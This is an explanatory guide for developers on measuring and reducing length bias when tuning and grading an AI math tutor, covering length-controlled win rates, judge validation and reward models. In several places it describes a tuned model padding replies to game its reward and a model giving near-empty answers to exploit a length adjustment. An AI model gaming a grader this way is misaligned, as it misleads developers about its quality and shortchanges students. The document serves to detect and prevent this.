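The developer can first give the same few hundred student questions to the starting model and the tuned model and compare the average lengths of their replies. The lengths also need to be compared by type of mistake, because a student who has made a slip needs far fewer words than one who has missed the idea. If the tuned model gives both students about 250 words, the length no longer depends on what the student needs.

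The developer should also plot length against reward for the tuned model's own replies, since Park and colleagues found that length bias can appear in these replies even when the training data shows no sign of it. If the reward has risen overall but hardly at all among replies of similar length, the model has mostly learned to write longer replies. Comparing saved copies of the model from different points in training can show when this started. It is a warning sign if replies keep getting longer after teachers' ratings have stopped improving.

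Reading a sample of replies will show what the extra words do. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases as common padding. A tutor might repeat the student's question, explain a second method after the first has worked, or end every reply with the same study advice. Such additions can also change how the tutor teaches. If fewer replies end with a question and more contain the final answer, the model is moving from explanation A towards explanation B.

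If a tutor was trained on a rubric, the developer should look at scores on the criteria for what a reply includes separately from scores on the criteria for what it leaves out, because the total can rise from the first kind alone. Teachers can help decide whether the extra material is padding. The developer can delete the sentences that seem unnecessary, then show the full replies to some teachers and the shortened replies to others. If both versions get similar ratings for how well they would help the student, the deleted sentences were probably padding.

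## Separating length from quality in a comparison

Suppose a developer is choosing between two assistants. Assistant A explains things in the style of explanation A, and Assistant B in the style of explanation B. Teachers compare the two assistants' answers to 1,000 student questions and prefer Assistant B's 60% of the time. But Assistant B tends to write more, and raters often favour longer answers for reasons unrelated to teaching. The developer therefore needs to know how Assistant B would do if both wrote the same amount.

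### Comparing answers of similar length

The developer can start by sorting the comparisons by how much longer Assistant B's answer was. Take these invented figures:

| Length of Assistant B's answer | Comparisons | Assistant B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 words of Assistant A's | 200 | 48% |
| 50 to 150 words longer | 300 | 56% |
| Over 150 words longer | 500 | 67% |

When the answers were about equally long, Assistant B had no lead. But 200 comparisons give a 95% interval of about 41% to 55%, so teachers could still slightly prefer either assistant at similar length.

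Those 200 questions may also be unusual. Assistant A may write as much as Assistant B only when a student asks for a full solution. The top row would then measure which assistant gives better full solutions, but not which gives better hints. If Assistant B always wrote 200 words more than Assistant A, the row would be empty.

The developer can get round this by producing matched pairs, which are answers to the same question at about the same length. One way is to sample several answers from each assistant and pair the closest in length. If the lengths never overlap, someone has to rewrite an answer. For example, explanation B could shrink to about 50 words:

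> Fractions need the same denominator before they can be added. The lowest common multiple of 4 and 8 is 8. Multiplying the top and bottom of 3/4 by 2 gives 6/8. Adding the numerators gives 6/8 + 1/8 = 7/8. As a check, 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, which equals 7/8.

A teacher who compares the short version of B with explanation A is choosing between a full solution and a question that leaves the last step to the student, and length hardly affects the choice. But the short version omits B's list of multiples and study advice, so a teacher who rejects it would not necessarily reject the full version.

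*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts the AlpacaEval benchmark to compare answers of similar length. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with fixed reference answers. The adapted version has five reference answers per instruction, each in a different 200-word length band, and uses the one in the same band as the model's answer.

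They used it to check how much of the improvement from DPO was due to length. DPO lengthened the average answer of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 from 184 words to 267. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the ordinary references and by 7.0 points against the length-matched ones. For the smallest version of the model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching, unlike in the WebGPT experiment by Singhal and colleagues. A tutor would need narrower bands, though, because explanation A and a reply four times as long would both fall under 200 words.

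### A logistic model with a term for length

Bands discard most of the data. A logistic model uses all 1,000 comparisons:

$$P(\text{B wins})=\sigma(\theta+\varphi d)$$

Here $d$ is the length of Assistant B's answer minus the length of Assistant A's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across the comparisons. The length coefficient $\varphi$ describes how strongly the choices depend on length, and $\theta$ is Assistant B's advantage when the answers are equally long. The developer fits $\varphi$ and $\theta$ to the teachers' choices, then sets $d$ to zero to get the adjusted win rate.

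Suppose Assistant B's answers are one standard deviation longer and the fitted $\varphi$ is 0.5. Treating every comparison as if it had this average difference, the calculation is:

$$\theta+0.5\times 1=\log\frac{0.60}{0.40}=0.405$$

$$\theta=0.405-0.5=-0.095$$

$$\sigma(-0.095)\approx 0.48$$

Assistant B's adjusted win rate is about 48%, so its lead disappears. This doesn't mean Assistant A is better. If $\varphi$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the adjusted win rate could be anywhere from 53% to 43%.

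The model can estimate $\varphi$ only if the length difference varies from question to question. If Assistant B always wrote exactly 200 words more, a large advantage for Assistant B with no length bias would explain the teachers' choices just as well as a small advantage with a strong length bias.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and style control

This kind of adjustment became common in 2024. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the baseline, the model that supplies the reference answers. They fitted

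$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\varphi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{|y_m|-|y_b|}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

where $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference. The last term allows for the difficulty of each instruction, $\gamma_x$, which can affect the two models differently. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average over the instructions.

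The function $\tanh$ makes each extra word count for less as the length gap grows. In the example above, it would reduce the length term from 0.5 to 0.38 and give Assistant B an adjusted win rate of 51% instead of 48%. A developer should treat both results as a tie, since applying $\tanh$ is enough to change the winner.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length adjustment by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The adjusted win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

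The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena's votes were not adjusted for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 favoured long answers more than people did, although people may also have favoured them to some extent.

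A model can exploit the adjustment by giving very short answers when it would otherwise do badly. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the basic adjustment raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to length. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%. A tutor that replied "7/8" whenever it could not explain a sum might benefit in the same way, so the developer should also read the shortest answers.

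Chatbot Arena introduced its own version, called style control, in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that the Arena added length and three kinds of formatting to the Bradley–Terry model behind its rankings. It measures the length difference in proportion to the total:

$$\frac{|y_1|-|y_2|}{|y_1|+|y_2|}$$

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Explanations A and B, measured in words, differ by 0.68. The Arena then rescales the differences so that it can compare the effects of different features.

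LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length and coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. When it left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so the higher figure partly reflected the effect of length. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Both methods remain in use. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page lists style control as the default view of the Arena's text leaderboard for 28 October 2026. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the Arena has also tried controlling for emoji and emotional tone. Researchers report length-controlled win rates when they test corrections to reward models, as in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*.

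Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard based on votes cast during ordinary chats. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th place to 10th. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the wait as a sign of more careful thought.

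The same correction may not suit every task. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the Arena returned its search leaderboard to unadjusted scores because style affected votes differently in search. A tutor's hints and full solutions likewise need separate length coefficients.

### When the extra words do the teaching

The main objection to these adjustments is that extra content often makes an explanation more helpful, as adding the missing step from 3/4 to 6/8 makes A more helpful to a novice. If longer answers in the data usually win because they contain such steps, the model's estimate of the length effect will include the benefit of those steps, so the adjustment will remove a real improvement. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis cannot rule this out.

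Hu and colleagues argue that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable because it departs from human judgments. They had GPT-4 write concise answers, detailed answers, and answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic. The table shows how often each kind beat the reference answers.

| | People, ordinary references | GPT-4, unadjusted | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, matched references |
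|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concise** | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| **Detailed** | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| **Detailed, relevant and logical** | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled figures are far from those in the first column. But people in the first column's comparisons saw answers of different lengths, so their choices may contain the length bias that the adjustment is meant to remove. The last column is a fairer test, although it uses different reference answers. In every row, the length-controlled figure is closer to the last column's figure than the unadjusted one is.

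The bottom row still supports the objection. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 58.9% of the time even against references of similar length, but the length-controlled figure is only 49.4%. The adjustment seems to have removed some real quality along with the length bias.

### Adding filler and deleting sentences

The developer can learn more about whether raters reward length or quality by editing the explanations and collecting new ratings. If adding a sentence of filler raises the score, raters are rewarding length, because the sentence teaches nothing. If deleting a sentence lowers the score, raters value something in it.

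The developer should decide which way the score ought to move before collecting any ratings. For the student who wrote 4/12, the predictions might be:

| Edit | The score should |
|---|---|
| Add to A: "Fractions come up in many parts of mathematics, so it is well worth taking the time to understand them properly." | Stay the same or fall |
| Add to A the nine-word sentence about where the 6 comes from | Rise |
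| Delete from A the sentence about different-sized pieces | Fall |
| Delete from A the closing question | Fall |
| Delete from B the study advice | Stay the same or rise |
| Delete from B the list of multiples | Stay the same or rise |

Each rater should see only one version of an explanation, since a rater who saw both would easily spot the edit. Raters should compare both versions with the same competing explanation. Detecting a fall in win rate from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400 ratings of each version, so making the same kind of edit to many explanations and combining the results is more practical than testing every sentence of one.

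Deletion can give misleading results when two sentences serve the same purpose. B states that the answer is 7/8 and then checks it in decimals. Deleting the decimal check might not change the score, but that wouldn't prove that checking an answer is useless. A deletion can also leave a gap that makes the next sentence hard to follow, so the developer should reread each edited version.

#### Desirability and information

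Hu and colleagues used edits like these to study why GPT-4 prefers longer answers. They divide the quality a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

$$Q(y\mid x)\propto D(y\mid x)+H(y\mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, and does not depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer. It is estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. $H$ usually grows with length, but repeating a sentence adds nothing to it.

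With GPT-4 as the judge, an answer pasted three times won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won, although they contained about as much information as the originals. Answers to a prompt asking for thorough coverage beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones. Crude padding therefore did not raise win rates with GPT-4, but an assessor would need to run the same test on any other automatic judge.

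The split is less useful for judging what a student needs. B's list of multiples adds information, so it would increase $H$, but this student can do the sum without it. Desirability doesn't capture the problem either, because the list is correct and relevant to fractions. To detect the problem, raters need to know which student the explanation is for.

#### Using filler to check the adjustment

The developer can also use the filler test to get a second estimate of $\varphi$. Suppose adding enough filler to lengthen an answer by one standard deviation has the same effect on the ratings as a length coefficient of 0.1. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 in the earlier example changes Assistant B's adjusted win rate to $\sigma(0.405-0.1)$, or about 58%.

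The original 0.5 may be too high because it includes useful content that comes with length. But 0.1 may be too low, because obvious filler annoys raters, while extra material that looks thorough may impress them. Assistant B's win rate at equal length is probably between 48% and 58%. If the developer needs a more precise answer, rating more matched pairs is better than refining the formula further.

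### Length and quality in tutors' replies

Two recent studies measured how length relates to rated quality in feedback to students. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (December 2025) analysed 2,444 replies that human tutors and seven language models wrote to students' mistakes in mathematics. They added up labels for four of the dimensions that Maurya and colleagues defined: recognising the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear.

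They then compared replies within the same conversation, so that a hard problem could not make one tutor look worse than another. These are the estimated effects of increasing each feature by one standard deviation while holding the others constant:

| Feature of the reply | Effect on quality score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.26 |
| **Asks the student to explain their reasoning** | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
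| **Prompts the student to get or check an answer** | 0.59 | 0.47 to 0.70 |
| **Varied vocabulary** | 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.77 |

Quality had a detectable link with asking for reasoning but not with length. A request for reasoning can be short, as when one tutor wrote, "Why are you adding 10mph?" The closing question in explanation A asks for a result, so it is closer to the third row.

The finding on length is weaker than it appears. The interval reaches 0.26, so length could have an effect as large as the one estimated for asking about reasoning. The prompt also limited the language models to one sentence, so few replies can have been nearly as long as explanation B. The analysis may also have attributed some of length's effect to varied vocabulary, since the models' replies were both longer and more varied than the expert tutors'.

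The second study, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, August 2026), found that longer feedback tended to score higher. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments on students' descriptions of short programs, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote 90. Three researchers scored each comment from 0 to 10 for acknowledging what was right, identifying a problem, giving guidance, not revealing the answer and using a conversational tone.

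Across the ten writers, average length and average score had a correlation of 0.50. With so few writers, this could easily be chance ($p=0.143$), and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. A single writer can also change the result considerably. Leaving out the assistant with the longest comments raises the correlation to 0.74, while leaving out the one with the highest score lowers it to 0.35.

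The exceptions are more informative about teaching than the correlation is. The assistant with the longest comments averaged 83 words but scored only 7.80, mainly because the comments gave away too much of the answer. Another averaged 22 words and scored 8.23. The best assistant, who was also a co-instructor on the course, averaged 65 words, scored 9.63, and consistently addressed every rubric criterion.

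Chen and colleagues compared whole writers without controlling for what their comments contained. Someone who writes more has more room to acknowledge what is right, identify the problem and suggest a next step, so some link with length is unsurprising. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun compared individual replies and held several of their features constant, which removes much of that link, so the two results are compatible. Some extra length probably helps when it makes room for useful teaching, but neither study shows whether 250-word explanations teach better than 50-word ones.

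### Choosing a measure

The table shows what the developer could learn from each measure about explanations A and B, or about the assistants that write like them. All the measures depend on ratings, so none shows what a student has learned or how the student would reply.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Applied to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw win rate** | Which answers raters prefer | Whether they prefer them for length or teaching | Assistant B wins 60% |
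| **Win rate within a length band** | Whether a lead remains when answers are about equally long | Questions on which the lengths always differ | Assistant B wins 48% when the answers are within 50 words; explanations A and B are too far apart to count |
| **Matched pairs** | Which approach raters prefer at a given length | The value of anything lost or added in rewriting | The 50-word version of B tests telling against asking, but not the list of multiples |
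| **Length-adjusted win rate** | How much of a lead follows length across all the comparisons | Whether the extra words were useful | Assistant B falls to 48%, or to 58% with the coefficient from the filler test |
| **Filler test** | Credit for words that teach nothing | Credit for relevant material that this student does not need | A should not score higher with the sentence about fractions in mathematics |
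| **Deletion test** | Which sentences affect the score | The value of sentences that repeat each other's work | A should score lower without its closing question; B should not score lower without the study advice |
| **Ratings of specific teaching moves** | Whether the answer addresses the mistake and leaves the student something to do | Unneeded material, unless the rubric penalizes it | A does both; B does neither |

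## Checking automatic graders before relying on them

At two minutes per reply, a teacher would need more than 2,600 hours to score eight sampled replies to each of 10,000 student questions during training. Developers therefore leave most of the scoring to an automatic grader. Some use an LLM judge, a language model with a prompt that tells it how to score or compare responses. Others train a reward model on people's choices between responses.

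Before using a grader, the developer should find out how often it agrees with teachers and how its scores change when only the length of the explanation changes.

### LLM judges

A judge is quick to set up because the developer only has to write a prompt. Maurya and colleagues tested Prometheus 2, a model trained to evaluate other models' writing, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, as judges of the tutoring replies in MRBench. The prompt contained the conversation, the tutor's reply, the definition of one dimension and its three labels. The judge wrote a sentence of feedback and a score from 1 to 3.

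On most dimensions, the scores tended to correlate negatively with the human labels. On the guidance dimension, Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the labels for novice tutors' replies and −0.21 with those for GPT-4's replies. Sounding human was the only dimension with a positive correlation for every tutor, and the highest of these correlations was 0.18.

Random scores would give a correlation near zero, so −0.72 suggests that the judge was scoring in reverse. The prompt may have caused this, because on most dimensions 1 meant "yes", the good label, and 3 meant "no", whereas on most scoring scales a higher number is better. But on the dimension for revealing the answer, 3 was the good label, and the correlation for novices was still −0.56, so a reversed scale can't fully explain the negative correlations. Maurya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it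 covered only one prompt and two models. A developer can catch a reversed scale early by giving the judge a few replies with obvious labels, such as a bare "7/8".

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same problem, held for a workshop on language technology in education. More than 50 teams built systems to label tutors' replies on four of the MRBench dimensions. Petukhova and Kochmar report that the best scores ranged from 58.3 for guidance to 71.8 for recognising the mistake.

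These are macro F1 scores out of 100. The F1 score for a label is high only if the system finds most of the replies that deserve the label and rarely gives it to others. Macro F1 averages the scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 80% of replies deserved a "yes", a system that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 30. The best systems had clearly learned more than to give the most common answer. Guidance was probably the hardest dimension because the system has to work out whether a hint is correct and relevant, whereas replies that recognise a mistake often do so in familiar words.

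#### Judging pairs of replies

Petukhova and Kochmar asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose between two replies rather than label a single reply. They gave each model the conversation, the correct solution and both replies, and had it write brief reasons before choosing. On 337 pairs that people had already compared, the models' choices matched the human choice 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt.

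The best of the four prompts gave a short list of what a strong reply should do. Longer prompts, with the full hierarchy of criteria or a nine-step checklist, did no better. Combining the three models raised agreement to only 67%. If three models were each right about 65% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 72% of the time. The smaller improvement suggests that the models often made the same mistakes, so adding more models is a poor substitute for checking them against people.

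Most of these pairs were close calls on which the human annotators also sometimes disagreed, so no judge could have matched every choice. The three models are also older, and a current model may do better. Still, at 66% agreement, about 340 of the judge's labels on 1,000 similar pairs would differ from a person's choice. Petukhova and Kochmar concluded that the judges were not reliable enough to label data on a large scale.

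### Reward models for teaching

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, trained a reward model to recognise scaffolding. They started with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters and gave it pairs of tutor replies. The preferred reply had more of the features they wanted, such as a guiding question. The rejected reply had fewer of them or gave away part of the solution. They also tried adding a margin, $m$, to the usual loss:

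$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is the number of extra desired features in the preferred reply. If $m$ is 3, a score gap of 3 gives the same loss as a gap of zero would without the margin, so training pushes the two scores further apart. In the reported test, the margin widened the average gap from 2.60 to 7.68, but accuracy fell from 80% to 79%. A large score gap therefore does not show that the grader has ranked the two replies correctly.

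The kind of training data mattered more than the amount. A model trained on 22,000 pairs generated from step-by-step solutions reached 60% accuracy. One trained on 4,500 pairs based on MRBench's human labels reached 80%, and adding pairs from conversations with human teachers raised that to 84%.

#### An easy test and a harder one

Macina and colleagues measured accuracy on 482 pairs from Bridge, a collection of online tutoring conversations in which expert teachers had improved novice tutors' replies. The final model scored the expert's reply higher in 84% of the pairs.

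Petukhova and Kochmar suspect that this test is too easy because the novice replies are often stock phrases such as "try again" or "check your answer". MRBench's labels support this suspicion. Of the 60 novice replies that Maurya and colleagues took from Bridge, only seven gave correct and relevant guidance, and only one made the next step clear. A grader can learn to reject stock phrases without learning to tell good guidance from mediocre.

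Length may also help a grader pass. In those 60 conversations, the expert replies averaged 75 characters and the novice replies 45, so a rule that always chose the longer reply might do well.

For a harder test, Petukhova and Kochmar used 414 pairs of replies based on their annotators' choices. They inferred some of these pairs from others. If an annotator preferred the first reply to the second and the second to the third, they recorded the first as better than the third. Macina and colleagues' model was right on 69% of the pairs, even though it may have seen some of the replies in training.

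#### Training pairs that differ in one respect

Preference data don't record why a rater chose a reply, so Petukhova and Kochmar had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite MRBench replies to make one aspect better or worse and leave the rest much the same.

For example, a worse version of A could replace "You added the tops and the bottoms separately" with "There is a small mistake in your answer." Both sentences have eight words, so a grader trained on this pair has to learn that naming the mistake is better. Two annotators checked samples of the new pairs and agreed with the intended ranking in 97% and 92% of cases.

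Petukhova and Kochmar then trained a reward model with only 0.5 billion parameters. It reached 68% on the harder test when trained on pairs ranked by MRBench's weighted labels. Its score rose to 74% when the training data also included either pairs in which the rewrite better identified and located the mistake or pairs in which the rewrite addressed the student's misunderstanding more directly.

The table compares the graders on both tests. Skywork-Reward-V2 and RewardAnything are general reward models with eight billion parameters each. Petukhova and Kochmar gave RewardAnything a description of good tutoring to follow.

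| Grader | Expert against novice replies | Human tutoring preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **LLM judges** | Below 70% | 58% to 66% |
| **General reward models** | Slightly above 50% | Skywork-Reward-V2: 64%; RewardAnything: 68% |
| **Model from Macina and colleagues** | 84% | 69% |
| **Best model from Petukhova and Kochmar** | 83%, on a smaller set of pairs | 74% |

The first and second columns cover different judges and general reward models. But Skywork-Reward-V2 shows a clear contrast between general and teaching ability. *One Bias After Another* reports that this model led RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, with 89.4%. A high score on that test is not enough reason to trust a grader to assess teaching.

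The 74% is probably a little too high as well, because it was the best result from 17 mixtures of training data, all compared on the same test pairs. Adding the same rewrites hardly helped two larger models, which stayed between 68% and 70%. Many of the human choices also came from a single annotator. The evidence that a small, specialised grader can match a much larger general one is stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture.

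A developer who copies the method should compare the lengths of the rewrites and the originals. Adding a sentence about the student's mistake usually makes a reply longer, so these pairs could teach the grader to prefer longer replies. Including pairs in which the rewrite is worse but no shorter would help prevent this.

### Padded and truncated answers

A grader can agree with people for the wrong reason, particularly if both favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on general questions, using two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a model rewrote an answer to add detail without new facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. In another 25, the researcher cut a full answer from an average of 485 words to 182, so the longer version was more complete.

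Both kinds of pair are necessary because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get every truncation pair right, while one that always chose the shorter answer would never reward padding but would fail every truncation pair.

In the table, the length score is the share of the first 50 pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means no overall preference. The detailed prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. With this prompt, the judge compared each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. The last column gives the judge's agreement with people's choices on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions.

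| Judge | Length score, simple prompt | Length score, detailed prompt | Chose the complete answer, simple prompt | Agreement with people, simple → detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | 65.0% → 69.5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 66.0% → 65.5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | 63.5% → 71.0% |
| **GPT-4o** | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | 65.0% → 65.7% |
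| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | 58.0% → 69.5% |

All five judges usually recognised the complete answer, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also clearly favoured longer answers that added no new facts. Claude and GPT-4o may have had no length preference, because with 50 pairs and few ties, a score has a margin of error of roughly 0.25. Soumik's conclusion that Claude prefers concise answers is therefore less certain.

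With the detailed prompt, Claude, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed more closely with people's choices, but all three also shifted towards preferring longer answers. Two of the prompt's five criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, may reward length. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect on GPT-4o, whose length score rose to +0.26. People may also favour longer answers on MT-Bench, in which case a judge could agree with them more often partly because it shares their bias. A developer who chose a prompt only because it increased agreement with people could therefore make the length bias worse.

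The padding also needs checking. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored the judges by actual length, so in those pairs a judge that preferred the longer answer was choosing the original, not the padded version.

### Concise, verbose and wrong answers

For each question in its school mathematics test, *One Bias After Another* used Llama 3.1 8B to write a correct answer and a wrong one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. Llama then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. The reward model compared the wrong answer with each version of the correct one. If length made no difference, the reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

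| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| **DeBERTa (2023)** | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| **Skywork, Qwen 0.6B** | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| **Skywork, Qwen 8B** | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| **AllenAI, Llama 8B** | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| **Skywork, Llama 8B** | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar. Its 83.7% came from preferring the longer answer. The four newer models had the opposite bias, choosing the wrong answer more often when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and *One Bias After Another* suggests that they overcorrected. A small model wrote the verbose versions and may have added mistakes, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

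The last model in the table is the Skywork-Reward-V2 that led the general benchmark. If a developer used it to grade a tutor, it might reject a worked example that a novice needed, and the developer might see the shorter replies and assume that they had improved.

#### A version for tutoring

The developer can build a similar test from teaching examples to check for teaching quality as well as correctness. For the student who wrote 4/12, the good explanation could be the 56-word version of A, with its missing step added. The weak one could be the 50-word version of B, which gives the full solution and ignores the mistake. The third would be the good explanation plus 150 words of general remarks about fractions.

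The grader should prefer the good explanation to the weak one. Its success rate with the padded version is harder to interpret, because padding makes an explanation worse for the student. Teachers should judge the same pairs, so that the developer can compare how padding changes their choices and the grader's. If teachers choose the good explanation over the weak one 90% of the time and the padded one 80% of the time, a grader that falls from 90% to 55% penalizes length too much, and one that rises to 95% rewards it.

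### Formatting, order and the student's own answer

Formatting affected most of Soumik's judges more than length did. Given the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold text, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time. In a small check of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Explanation B has a list of multiples and separate steps, so it would suit this formatting better than A. The developer can remove the formatting before grading to see how much of B's score depends on it.

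A judge's choice between two answers can also depend on their order. A common remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the choices differ. This helped Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench, but on a set of pairs in which one answer was clearly better, it significantly lowered the accuracy of three of the five judges by turning correct choices into ties. A developer should check for both effects before adopting the rule. Order doesn't affect reward models that score each answer separately.

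The text that a tutor's grader scores also includes many wrong answers from students. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models by adding a wrong suggestion to questions they could otherwise get right. The models then preferred a response that agreed with the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. A grader with this fault might reward a tutor for telling the student that 4/12 is correct.

### How accurate a grader needs to be

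A mediocre grader can still compare two assistants if its errors are random. Suppose teachers would prefer Assistant A's reply to 60% of questions, and the grader agrees with them on 70% of pairs, whichever assistant they prefer. Assistant A would win $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3$, or 54%, of the graded comparisons. Its lead would look smaller than it is, but 1,000 comparisons would usually be enough to detect it. If the errors favour the longer reply, more comparisons will only make the developer more confident in a biased result.

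A grader used for training needs to be better than one used only for comparison, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader overrates. Macina and colleagues warn that a tutor could learn to exploit their reward model in this way.

A grader's overall accuracy can hide a bias toward longer explanations. Suppose teachers preferred the longer explanation in 70% of pairs, and a grader agrees with them on 80% of all pairs. The grader could be right on 95% of the pairs where teachers preferred the longer explanation but only 45% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than chance.

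### A checklist for validating a grader

The developer should run these checks on student questions that were not used to train the grader or write its prompt. An accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points when measured on 400 pairs, and about 8 when measured on 100.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with teachers** | Compare the grader's choices with teachers' on at least 400 pairs, and report hints, corrections and full solutions separately | The grader agrees with teachers much less often than two teachers agree with each other |
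| **Simple rules** | On the same pairs, try always choosing the longer reply, then always choosing the one that ends with a question | The grader barely beats either rule |
| **Accuracy by length** | Separate the pairs in which teachers preferred the longer reply from those in which they preferred the shorter one | Accuracy is much lower in one group |
| **Padding** | Add filler to good explanations, and check that the new versions are longer | The padded version often wins |
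| **Missing content** | Remove a step that the student needs | The incomplete version often wins |
| **Weak rival** | Compare a weak explanation with a good one, then with a padded copy of the good one | The grader's success rate changes much more than the teachers' does, or in the opposite direction |
| **Formatting and order** | Remove headings and bullet points; for a judge that compares pairs, also reverse the order | Many choices change |
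| **Student's mistake** | Compare a reply that accepts 4/12 with one that corrects it | The grader ever prefers the first |
| **New replies** | Repeat the checks on the tuned model's own replies, and whenever the judge's provider updates the model | Accuracy falls, or the preference for length grows |

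## Reducing length bias during training

A developer can correct length bias in the preference data, in the reward model or in the way the policy learns. Most of the remedies below shorten responses or weaken the link between length and reward. It is harder to do this without losing useful content, and harder still to show that the remedy has not introduced some other fault while reducing wordiness.

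### Balancing and rewriting the data

The simplest remedy is to balance the preference data by length before training any model. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by their difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one at each step. For example, if the preferred response was 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would discard 100 of the 300.

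They also tried random pairing, which takes a response that lost its comparison and adds a new pair in which it beats a response to an unrelated prompt. The reward model therefore has to take into account whether a response fits its prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy: original data** | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| **Accuracy: balanced** | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| **Accuracy: random pairing** | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
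| **Correlation of score with length: original data** | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| **Correlation of score with length: balanced** | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| **Correlation of score with length: random pairing** | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

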